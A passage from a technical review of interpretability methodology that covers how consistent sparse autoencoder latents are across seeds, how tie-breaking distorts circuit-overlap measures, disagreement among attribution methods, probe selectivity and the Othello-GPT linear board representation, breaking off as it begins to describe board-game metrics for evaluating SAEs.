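Latents come in no particular order, so latent 512 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 512 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

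By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. The fraction of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. The shared fraction fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training.

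Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite well where it would be active. The latent paired with it in the other SAE was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

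Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found somewhat better agreement in a larger experiment, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer seven of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The higher figures are probably partly due to the smaller dictionary and to a looser criterion, which required a similarity of 0.7 for the decoder direction alone.

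Switching off a set of unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions than switching off a set of stable latents a quarter of the size. Descriptions of the unstable latents more often mentioned surface details such as substrings and punctuation.

More surprisingly, the unstable latents of different SAEs lay in roughly the same region of activation space. One possible explanation is that the SAEs describe the same region using different directions, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, while latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that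 the explanation could be right, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

A researcher looking for a single latent that matches a sentiment probe may find none, even when several latents together span the probe's direction. A match found in one SAE may also be absent from another trained with a different seed, so it helps to repeat the search with a few other seeds.

The amount of training data matters as well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. The smaller runs did about as well as the references on a test of whether a single latent can predict a labelled property. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's criterion after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

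A weaker criterion would have hidden this. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings already gave 67% of latents the same partner. In one such pair, from a ReLU SAE and with middling similarity, the first latent responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests the runs started from the same seed. With different seeds, the overlap might be lower still.

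So two SAEs can pass the same probing test equally well while sharing few latents, much as the two methods in the invented case gave the same labels from perpendicular directions. The test can't show which dictionary is closer to the model's features, or whether either is close.

Even in the same SAE, a latent may fail to respond when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2, this rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of latents allowed per input rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction improved.

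The cause seems to be that many latents score close to the cutoff, so a small change in wording alters which of them make the top k. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases and those farthest from it on 0.6%. Some of these dropouts are legitimate, since a latent for a particular word should stop activating when the word disappears. But comparing latents with a probe on one phrasing of each text could easily overstate how well the two would agree on another phrasing.

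### Whether consistency can be improved

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reject the pessimistic reading of these results. They argue in *Position* that inconsistency comes largely from design and training choices, and that researchers should routinely measure it and try to reduce it. If findings depend on the random seed, they are hard for others to replicate, and every new SAE would need its latents interpreted from scratch.

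Their theoretical argument starts with activations that are each an exact sum of k directions from a dictionary. If no two different combinations of k directions produce the same vector, and the data contain enough different combinations, only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its directions. TopK SAEs enforce the limit of k by design. On artificial data with 16 known features, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. The researchers gave the TopK SAEs the right number of latents and the right k, which nobody knows for a real model.

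On language model activations, they report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This is the average cosine similarity over the best one-to-one pairing, ignoring sign, not the percentage of latents that are shared. If 60% of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass a threshold of 0.7. The gap between 0.80 and the 42% reported by Paulo and Belrose is therefore partly due to the different measures used.

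TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't seem to extend to real models. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent across seeds than TopK ones, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. At similar sparsity on GPT-2, 81% of ReLU latents were stable and 0.3% unstable, though the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, against 89% for TopK). Even with longer training, the unstable share of TopK latents leveled off at about 8%.

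The method that worked pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. Song and colleagues thus seem right that low consistency isn't inevitable, but the remedy that worked on GPT-2 requires several training runs.

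Results can also easily agree for artificial reasons. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed explains the good results of an earlier study that matched latents between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope. Runs that share a seed share a possible source of error, so their agreement is weak evidence that a different seed would produce the same result.

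### When two circuits overlap

Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* how much the choice of measure can matter for circuits. They applied the same methods to two models. Validation usually applies two methods to one model, but the problem of measuring overlap is the same.

Sheng and Fu's models learned to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A model had to produce the next command when given, for example, proofs of p and q and the goal "(p and q) or r". Four tasks needed a single rule of logic, and five combined several. Sheng and Fu generated all the examples from fixed rules, with random names and irrelevant premises, so they knew exactly which simple tasks each complex one contained.

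The models were transformers with eight layers, 128 attention heads per layer and about 416 million parameters. Sheng and Fu trained them first on correct answers and then by reinforcement learning. They also varied the share of weights forced to zero, from none to 90%. They mainly compared a dense model, with no weights forced to zero, with one that had 75% forced to zero.

They extracted a circuit by searching for a set of components that preserved the model's answer when they replaced everything outside the set with average activations. They did this for a compact core, a broader graph that included the components feeding into that core, and a graph chosen to keep the loss within a budget. They then took the ten highest-scoring entries from each model's circuit and calculated the Jaccard index.

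They scored each head by the number of circuit connections passing through it. They scored connections in groups defined by layer, by the types of component at each end, and by whether those components also appeared in the circuits for the simpler tasks. The table gives averages over 16 matched cases that both models solved and 16 near misses.

| What was compared | Solved by both | Near misses |
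|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups of connections, expected by chance | 0.155 | 0.137 |

According to the first row, the models share about eight of their ten most important heads on the cases both solved. But many heads tied on number of connections, and the software filled the remaining places in the order it listed the heads. Suppose 100 heads tie for all ten places in both models. If the software fills the places in list order, it picks the same ten heads for both models, for an overlap of 1. If it picks at random, the models share one head on average, for an overlap of about 0.05. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap fell almost to zero.

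A significance test had not exposed the problem because its random draws came only from heads that appeared in the top tens, which list order had already favored. Those draws gave an overlap of only about 0.2, so 0.666 looked highly significant.

A second scoring method used gradients to score individual weights, then added up the scores for each head. It produced no ties at the cutoff and also found almost no overlap between the models' top ten heads (0.0058, compared with 0.0053 expected by chance). Ranking heads by how much the loss changed when the researchers intervened on them gave an overlap of about 0.006.

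The result for connections is less clear-cut. The chance level in the table comes from random draws that favored high-scoring groups. Chance overlap for the solved cases fell to 0.126 when the draws treated all groups alike, which made the observed 0.163 borderline significant. The dense model's overlap with models that had 25%, 50% or 90% of their weights at zero exceeded the stricter chance level each time, so the near-random overlap appeared in only one pair of models.

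Noisy extraction could account for some of the low overlap between models, but extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 for connection groups, far above the overlap between models. In the sparse model, though, random draws reached 0.75 to 0.77, presumably because there were few groups to choose from. The order of the groups was better evidence of repeatability, because it matched between extractions much more closely than shuffled orders did.

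Sheng and Fu also compared two ways of choosing heads within one model, by counting their connections and by measuring how much the loss changed when they were removed. This is closer to the usual validation problem. Across the nine tasks, counting connections selected 90 heads in each model, including repeats. Of these, 31 in the dense model and 46 in the sparse model were among the 100 heads whose removal changed the loss most, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The two methods therefore overlapped more than chance would predict, but about two-thirds of the choices in the dense model and nearly half in the sparse model fell outside the top 100.

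Some coarser properties were robust. Repeated extractions ranked three training schemes by circuit size in the same order, as did two ways of representing attention in the larger graphs. These rankings can agree even if every circuit has different components. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers on circuits report how they extracted the circuit, their rule for ties, the random baseline and the level at which they compare circuits. These results come from small models on artificial proofs, but tied scores are not specific to Lean.

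Low overlap between two models' components doesn't prove that the models work differently, since the same algorithm can run on different components. Counting shared heads doesn't make sense for models of different sizes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require counting them. They alter parts of a model that lie outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact, and check whether the model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is near 1 if the activations resemble both about equally.

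Sun and Toneva ran their test on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier circuit studies, which found that models in the same family use the same algorithm and that the two families use different ones. But Sun and Toneva used those studies to decide which components lay outside the circuit, so any mistakes in the studies could also affect their test.

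## Whether earlier results are sound enough to serve as the standard

Validating a method by its agreement with an earlier result assumes that the earlier result is true of the model. If the earlier result is false, a sound new method will disagree with it and so fail the check. Attribution methods and probes are common sources of reference results, and researchers have had to reinterpret accepted findings from both.

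### Attention weights judged by gradient scores

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers combined a BiLSTM with an attention layer. The BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector h for each word. The attention layer gives each word a weight α, with all the weights adding up to one, and the classifier bases its prediction on the weighted average:

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + …

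Researchers often displayed attention weights as a heat map and took the highest-weighted words to be the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice by comparing attention with two other measures of a word's importance. These were the gradient score, which is the size of the slope of the output with respect to the word, and the leave-one-out score, which is how much deleting the word changes the output. They argued that faithful attention weights should correlate with both.

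They calculated Kendall's tau for each text and averaged over texts. They also tried a simpler model that encodes each word independently of its neighbors. Where the table gives two numbers, they are for the two classes the model could predict.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
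| IMDb film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM correlations are low because each vector can contain information from the whole text. A large weight on the vector at "waste" is then not necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

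The measure could be part of the problem. The IMDb reviews in their data average 179 words. Suppose ten of those words matter, and two methods rank those ten first, in the same order, but rank the other 169 at random. Of the 15,931 pairs of words, 14,196 contain only unimportant words, so tau would be about 0.11 even though the methods agree perfectly on the ten words that matter.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness. They reply that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradient and leave-one-out scores, yet that correlation is on average more than 0.2 higher than attention's correlation with either. The reply is reasonable but not decisive. A gradient approximates the effect of removing a word, so the two scores may well rank even the unimportant words similarly. They could also share an error, which would make them correlate more strongly with each other than with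 attention.

"Attention is not Explanation" does not treat the measures of feature importance it compares with attention as "ground truth", and it acknowledges that how strong the correlations ought to be is subjective. It argues that attention matched none of the plausible alternatives well.

Their second argument didn't depend on other attribution methods. For each text, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, moving the weight from "waste" to "was" had no visible effect on the output. They concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" was misleading, since one highlighting "was" would fit the prediction equally well.

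The best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), disputes this second argument but not the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the correlation experiments "convincing". But they object that a model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand are not weights that any trained model produced. The search also had great freedom, because it could set 179 numbers separately for each review to produce a single output. They also argue that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

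They also fixed all the attention weights at the same value. This barely hurt the classifier of baseball and hockey posts, whose F1 fell from 0.942 to 0.934, but the diabetes classifier's F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Attention weights can hardly explain a model's predictions if it does almost as well without them. This also affects the correlation experiment, where the baseball and hockey posts had the lowest correlations of any classification task.

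Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a whole model to reproduce the original predictions with different, "adversarial" attention weights. It did so, but its weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. They also gave the weights to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. On IMDb reviews, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. On a task about types of anemia, however, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals.

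So the trained attention weights contained information about which words matter, even though they correlated only weakly with gradient scores. A researcher who used gradient scores as the standard could have correctly concluded that attention measures something else, but not that it measures nothing. Neither side showed that the gradient scores were correct. Several later papers still modified attention, found that it now agreed better with other attribution methods, and presented this as evidence of greater faithfulness.

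### How far attribution methods agree with one another

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked whether any attribution method is good enough to be the standard in such a comparison. They compared attention with integrated gradients and four others. LIME hides random words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. DeepLIFT passes the difference from a baseline back through the network one layer at a time. Grad-SHAP adapts integrated gradients to use several baselines, and Deep-SHAP does the same for DeepLIFT.

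They ran these on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. Two of the datasets contain film reviews, and the other three contain sentence pairs for which the model must decide, for example, whether one sentence contradicts the other.

The five methods had an average tau of 0.27 with one another and 0.17 with attention. Among the five, the average was 0.43 on the BiLSTM but only 0.11 on DistilBERT. Some individual pairs fell much further:

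| Methods compared | Treebank, BiLSTM | Treebank, DistilBERT | IMDb, BiLSTM | IMDb, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

A researcher who validated DeepLIFT against integrated gradients on the BiLSTM would have reported excellent agreement. But the two methods give almost unrelated rankings on the same reviews when applied to another model of similar accuracy. Any support the first comparison gives DeepLIFT is therefore limited to the BiLSTM.

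Neely and colleagues left the comparison between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP out of their averages because the algorithms are so similar. Across all five datasets, the two methods correlated at 0.65 to 0.97 on the BiLSTM. Methods this similar would be expected to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. On DistilBERT the correlations were only 0.39 to 0.55. If changing the baselines makes that much difference, such details probably also explain part of the disagreement with less similar methods.

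Low agreement would be bad news if every text had one correct ranking of its words. If two methods put a pair of words in opposite orders, at least one of them must have that pair wrong. For rankings without ties, it follows that

τ(A, truth) + τ(B, truth) ≤ 1 + τ(A, B)

If τ(A, B) is 0.05 and one method correlates at 0.9 with the correct ranking, the other method's correlation with that ranking is at most 0.15. So disagreement limits how good the two methods can be on average. Agreement doesn't guarantee that either method is good, because two identical rankings can both be the reverse of the correct one.

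### Different rankings that are equally faithful

Neely and colleagues reject the assumption that there is a single correct ranking. A ranking compresses a model's behavior into an ordered list of words, and they argue that many different compressions could be equally faithful. In the sentence-pair tasks, for example, if two words together make one sentence contradict the other, there may be no answer to which word is more important.

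For example, an invented classifier gives a review two points if it contains "great", "superb" or both, and adds one point if it contains "funny". A review with all three words scores three.

| Word | Points lost by removing it | Points from keeping only this word | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| superb | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| funny | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value, which the SHAP methods draw on, is the average change in the model's output when a word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. Removing one word at a time ranks "funny" first, keeping only one word ranks it last, and Shapley values score all three words equally. Every number in the table is exactly right, yet if a researcher used the removal scores to validate the other two columns, both would fail.

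Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is unsuitable for evaluating attribution methods unless the correct ranking is available independently, so in their view the low correlations don't show that most of the methods are bad. They still consider agreement useful for finding out how methods relate to one another in practice.

Koenen and Wright (2024) reach a similar conclusion from simulated data in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They argue that attribution methods disagree mainly because they estimate different quantities, more than because they differ in quality. In one simulation, the output rises by one for every unit of a variable whose average is 2. When the variable equals 2, its slope is 1, its contribution relative to zero is 2, and its contribution relative to the average is 0. Different methods estimate each of these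 quantities.

The choice of baseline also shows how a measure of agreement can be misleading. Moving the baseline from zero to the average subtracts the same 2 from this variable's score for every input. Its scores under the two baselines therefore correlate perfectly across inputs, but the variable may fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom for a single input. Koenen and Wright found a milder version of this in the COMPAS data, which describe criminal defendants with seven variables. For many methods, the scores for a given variable correlated strongly across defendants, but the methods often ranked the variables differently for the same defendant.

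An earlier and larger comparison gives their account some support. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to tabular data, news text and images. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly disturbed inputs, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline, so we would expect this pattern if methods disagree mainly because they measure different things.

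It is probably not the whole explanation. Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks than for logistic regression, and they suggest that complex models may be harder to explain, with each method making different errors.

Every attribution method depends on choices such as the baseline and what it means for an input to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), argues that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct is therefore "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. If they are right, disagreement with an earlier result counts against a new method only when both are supposed to compute the same quantity.

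When two attribution methods disagree, sometimes one of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with the output 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, with a slope of 0.034. When both methods are used to estimate how much the input contributed relative to zero, integrated gradients gives the correct value of 0.993, while gradient times input gives 0.034, which is far too low.

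The disagreement between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT, with a tau of 0.05, is closer to this case. Both methods take the difference between the model's output for a text and its output for a baseline, and divide it among the words. Neely and colleagues used padding tokens as the baseline where a method needed one. The disagreement is therefore harder to dismiss as a difference in aims, although the same total can legitimately be divided in more than one way.

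### Choosing a reference by popularity or stability

Many people seem to choose a reference method by habit. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then showed a group of practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they had no way to decide. A new method that agrees with the popular choice therefore matches a convention, which may be unsound. Some popular saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, barely change even when a researcher randomizes the network.

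One could instead choose the most stable method, on the grounds that results that change with small changes in the data are unlikely to be right. Gan, Zikry and Allen looked for such a method for tabular data in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025). They split each dataset at random many times, retrained the models and compared the results. They distinguished within-method stability, which is whether one method gives similar results on different splits, from between-method stability, which is whether two methods give similar results on the same data.

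The interpretations were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions they were meant to explain. No method was consistently the most stable across datasets, and more accurate models did not have more stable interpretations. So a researcher would not have good reason to make a method's results the standard just because the method is generally considered stable or the model it explains is accurate. They would have to measure how stable the reference results are on the dataset in question.

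### Agreement across equally accurate models

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favor of agreement. It examines business researchers' use of SHAP and LIME to learn about the world, for instance about why customers leave. Wang and colleagues simulated datasets in which they knew how each variable affected the outcome, then checked whether the explanations got the direction of each effect and the relative importance of the variables right.

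The explanations looked good on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. Many models can predict equally well while relying on different variables, especially when the variables are correlated. Wang and colleagues trained sets of such models and measured how closely their explanations agreed. When the explanations agreed closely, they tended to match the true structure of the data, particularly on the relative importance of variables. Agreement between the models' predictions was a much poorer guide to whether the explanations matched that structure.

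Validation by agreement succeeds here because the comparison varies the choice of model, which is what could mislead the researcher. If every accurate model relies on income, it is probably impossible to predict well from the data without it. But an explanation of any one model is a poor basis for conclusions about customers if half of the accurate models use income and half use postcode.

Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover the situation of someone validating an SAE, because they compared explanations of different models, whereas validation usually compares different methods on one model. If SHAP had a flaw that affected every model alike, their comparison would not reveal it. They also judged explanations against the process that produced the data, rather than against what happens inside a network. Two equally accurate models may use different variables, and faithful explanations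 of them should then disagree.

### When a probe succeeds and the model does not use the information

High accuracy on new examples does not establish that a probing result is sound, because the probe may have learned to compute the answer from other information in the model's representations, or the model may not use the information the probe finds.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for the first possibility. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. These labels have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is then

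selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 95% accuracy, but one scores 60% on the control task and the other 90%. Their selectivity scores are then 35 and 5 points, respectively. The second probe is so good at memorizing arbitrary labels that its 95% is weak evidence that the model organizes words by part of speech.

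Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes had low selectivity on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were much more selective. Someone checking whether a new method located parts of speech in the right layer could therefore have found support for either layer, depending on whether they used accuracy or selectivity.

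A selective probe may still find information that the model ignores. To test for this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and looked at what the model did without it. They trained a linear probe with weights w and removed its direction from every activation h:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

The probe's score w·h′ is now always zero, so the probe can no longer tell the examples apart. Another probe might still find the property along a different direction, so they trained a new one and repeated the removal until no linear probe did better than guessing. They then measured how much worse BERT, an early transformer language model, became at predicting hidden words. Removing many directions harms the model whatever those directions encode, so they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

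A probe's accuracy at reading a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on that property, as tested by removing it from the model's representations. The test removes only what a linear probe can read, so the model may still have the property in another form. It may also remove other information that lies along the same directions.

How this affects validation depends on the new method's purpose. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations whether or not the model uses what they contain, so it could reasonably have a latent for an unused property, and a match with the probe would be correct about what the activations contain. A circuit method looks for components that affect the output, so it should find nothing for an unused property. A researcher who counted that as a failure to recover the probe's result would be marking a correct answer wrong.

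### Othello-GPT and the color of the discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on sequences of moves, such as "A4", to predict which moves are legal next. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the activations of a model that predicts Othello moves, to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer did very well. The researchers concluded that the model keeps track of the board and represents it nonlinearly. They also edited the activations until the nonlinear probe read a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new one,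 so the result had passed a test of whether the model uses the information.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent at three of the eight points they tested in the model. Always guessing the most likely state of each square gives 61.8%.

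| Probe | First point | Fourth point | Seventh point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

With the new labels, a linear probe was more accurate than the nonlinear probe had been with the old ones. A little algebra explains how the wrong labels could hide a linear code. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose the activation stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe for black needs a score am + bt + c that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

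- Black: a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to 2c > 0.
- White: a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which add up to 2c < 0.

No value of c satisfies both, so no linear probe can get all four cases right. A nonlinear probe can recover the color by multiplying m by t. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was accurate, but it seems to have done part of the computation itself, and they attributed the nonlinearity to the model.

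The intervention experiments had not revealed the mistake. Nanda and colleagues changed the color of a disc by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, then counted how many moves the model got wrong for the altered board. Without intervention, it averaged 2.72 errors. The original method reduced this to 0.12, and adding a single direction reduced it to 0.10. Both interventions showed that the model uses its representation of the board, but neither result alone could establish which description of that representation was simpler. The attention heads provided separate support for the new description, since some attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

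Nanda and colleagues say that their findings add to the original ones without contradicting them. This is fair for the main claim, that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. But the claim about the form of the representation changed, and that is the claim that matters for validating a method that looks for directions, such as an SAE.

Suppose a researcher had trained an SAE on Othello-GPT before the revision and found a latent that was active exactly when square D3 held a disc of the player about to move. The latent would be active for roughly half of the black discs on D3 and half of the white ones, so its F1 against the label "black on D3" would be about 0.5, and the researcher would have recorded a failure. Its F1 against "mine on D3" would be 1. The choice of labels matters in practice because researchers have since used board games to score SAEs.

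The revised result is also incomplete. Late in the game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model also uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. Changing the board representation still changed its predictions in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model apparently uses both the board representation and shortcuts. If a new method found such a shortcut, it would be correct even though the probing result doesn't include it.

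By 2025 the linear code had itself become a standard. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board state. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. To check whether a tree had picked out the right squares, the researchers compared its squares with those indicated by linear probes, and called the probe results "a reference ground truth".

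Singh and colleagues had good reasons to trust the earlier probing results, which several groups had by then confirmed. But the decision trees and the probes both describe squares as mine, yours or empty, so they would agree even if some neurons responded to a property that these labels leave out, just as color labels had once left out whose turn it was. They therefore also switched off the neurons that the trees linked to a particular pattern of discs. Outside the center of the board, this cut the probability of the corresponding move to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% where a different pattern did. The rules of Othello determine which pattern makes a move legal, so this check did not depend on the probes being right.

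## Sparse autoencoders checked against probes

Researchers usually check an SAE against a probe by k-sparse probing, or predicting the probed property from only the k most useful latents. The steps below follow *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), with film reviews as the example.

1. Run the model on labelled reviews and store the activation h at the last token of each, at one layer.
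2. Pass each h through the SAE's encoder to get z, the list of latent activations.
3. For each latent, subtract its average activation on the negative training reviews from its average on the positive ones. Keep the k latents with the largest difference, ignoring sign.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from those k numbers.
5. Train an ordinary probe on the whole of h with the same reviews, and compare the two classifiers on reviews outside the training set.

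The usual metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive review above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The third step can pick the wrong latent. Suppose one latent activates at 10 on a fifth of the positive reviews and at zero on everything else, while another activates at 1 on every positive review and at zero on every negative one. The average differences are 2 and 1, so with k = 1 the procedure keeps the first latent, which has an AUC of 0.6, even though the second has an AUC of 1. A larger k makes this mistake less likely.

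Researchers can also compare a probe's direction with a latent's encoder row or decoder column, but the right choice depends on the probe. Suppose the first entry of an activation is sentiment plus the number of exclamation marks, and the second is the number of exclamation marks alone. A probe that reads sentiment exactly needs the weights (1, −1), because it has to subtract the exclamation marks. But more positive sentiment moves the activation along (1, 0), so the latent's decoder column should point that way. A perfect probe and a perfect latent's decoder column would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses decoder directions as the learned features because encoder weights may reflect more than the signal of interest. A logistic probe is best compared with encoder rows. If exclamation marks are equally common in both classes, the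 difference between the classes' average activations is best compared with decoder columns.

### Containing what the probe found, and improving on it

If the best of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents has an AUC of 0.95 for sentiment, that latent separates positive from negative reviews well on this kind of text. It might track something that only accompanies sentiment in these reviews, and the model might not use it. The score is also little evidence about the latents that nobody examined.

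A high score with a larger k is weaker evidence about individual latents. A classifier with 128 latents can combine many that each track something else, much as an ordinary probe combines entries of h that mean nothing by themselves. At the extreme, a researcher can train a probe on the reconstruction ĥ, which draws on every latent. A high score for that probe shows only that the SAE has kept the information somewhere.

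These tests all check whether the SAE contains what the probe found. Many studies instead measure whether the SAE is more useful than the probe, and the results can differ. The encoder computes z from h alone, so z can't carry information about sentiment that h lacks. With unlimited representative data and a flexible enough classifier, using z could not give better results than using h. An SAE probe can outperform an ordinary probe only if the latents make the right answer easier to find when data are limited or misleading. An SAE with a perfect sentiment latent might therefore only match an ordinary probe, which would still be a success as a check on the SAE's validity.

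### Chess and Othello boards

Board games suit the question of containment because the rules determine the correct label for every square. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs for each of two small transformers, Othello-GPT and a model of the same design trained on 16 million human chess games. Each of their main labels described one square, such as "there is a white knight on f3". This gave 768 properties in chess (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and 128 in Othello.

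They read the activations only at the point just before White moves. At that point, "White" and "mine" mean the same thing, so they avoided the labelling problem that affected the first Othello probes.

Their first metric, coverage, takes the latent that best detects each property and averages the resulting F1 scores:

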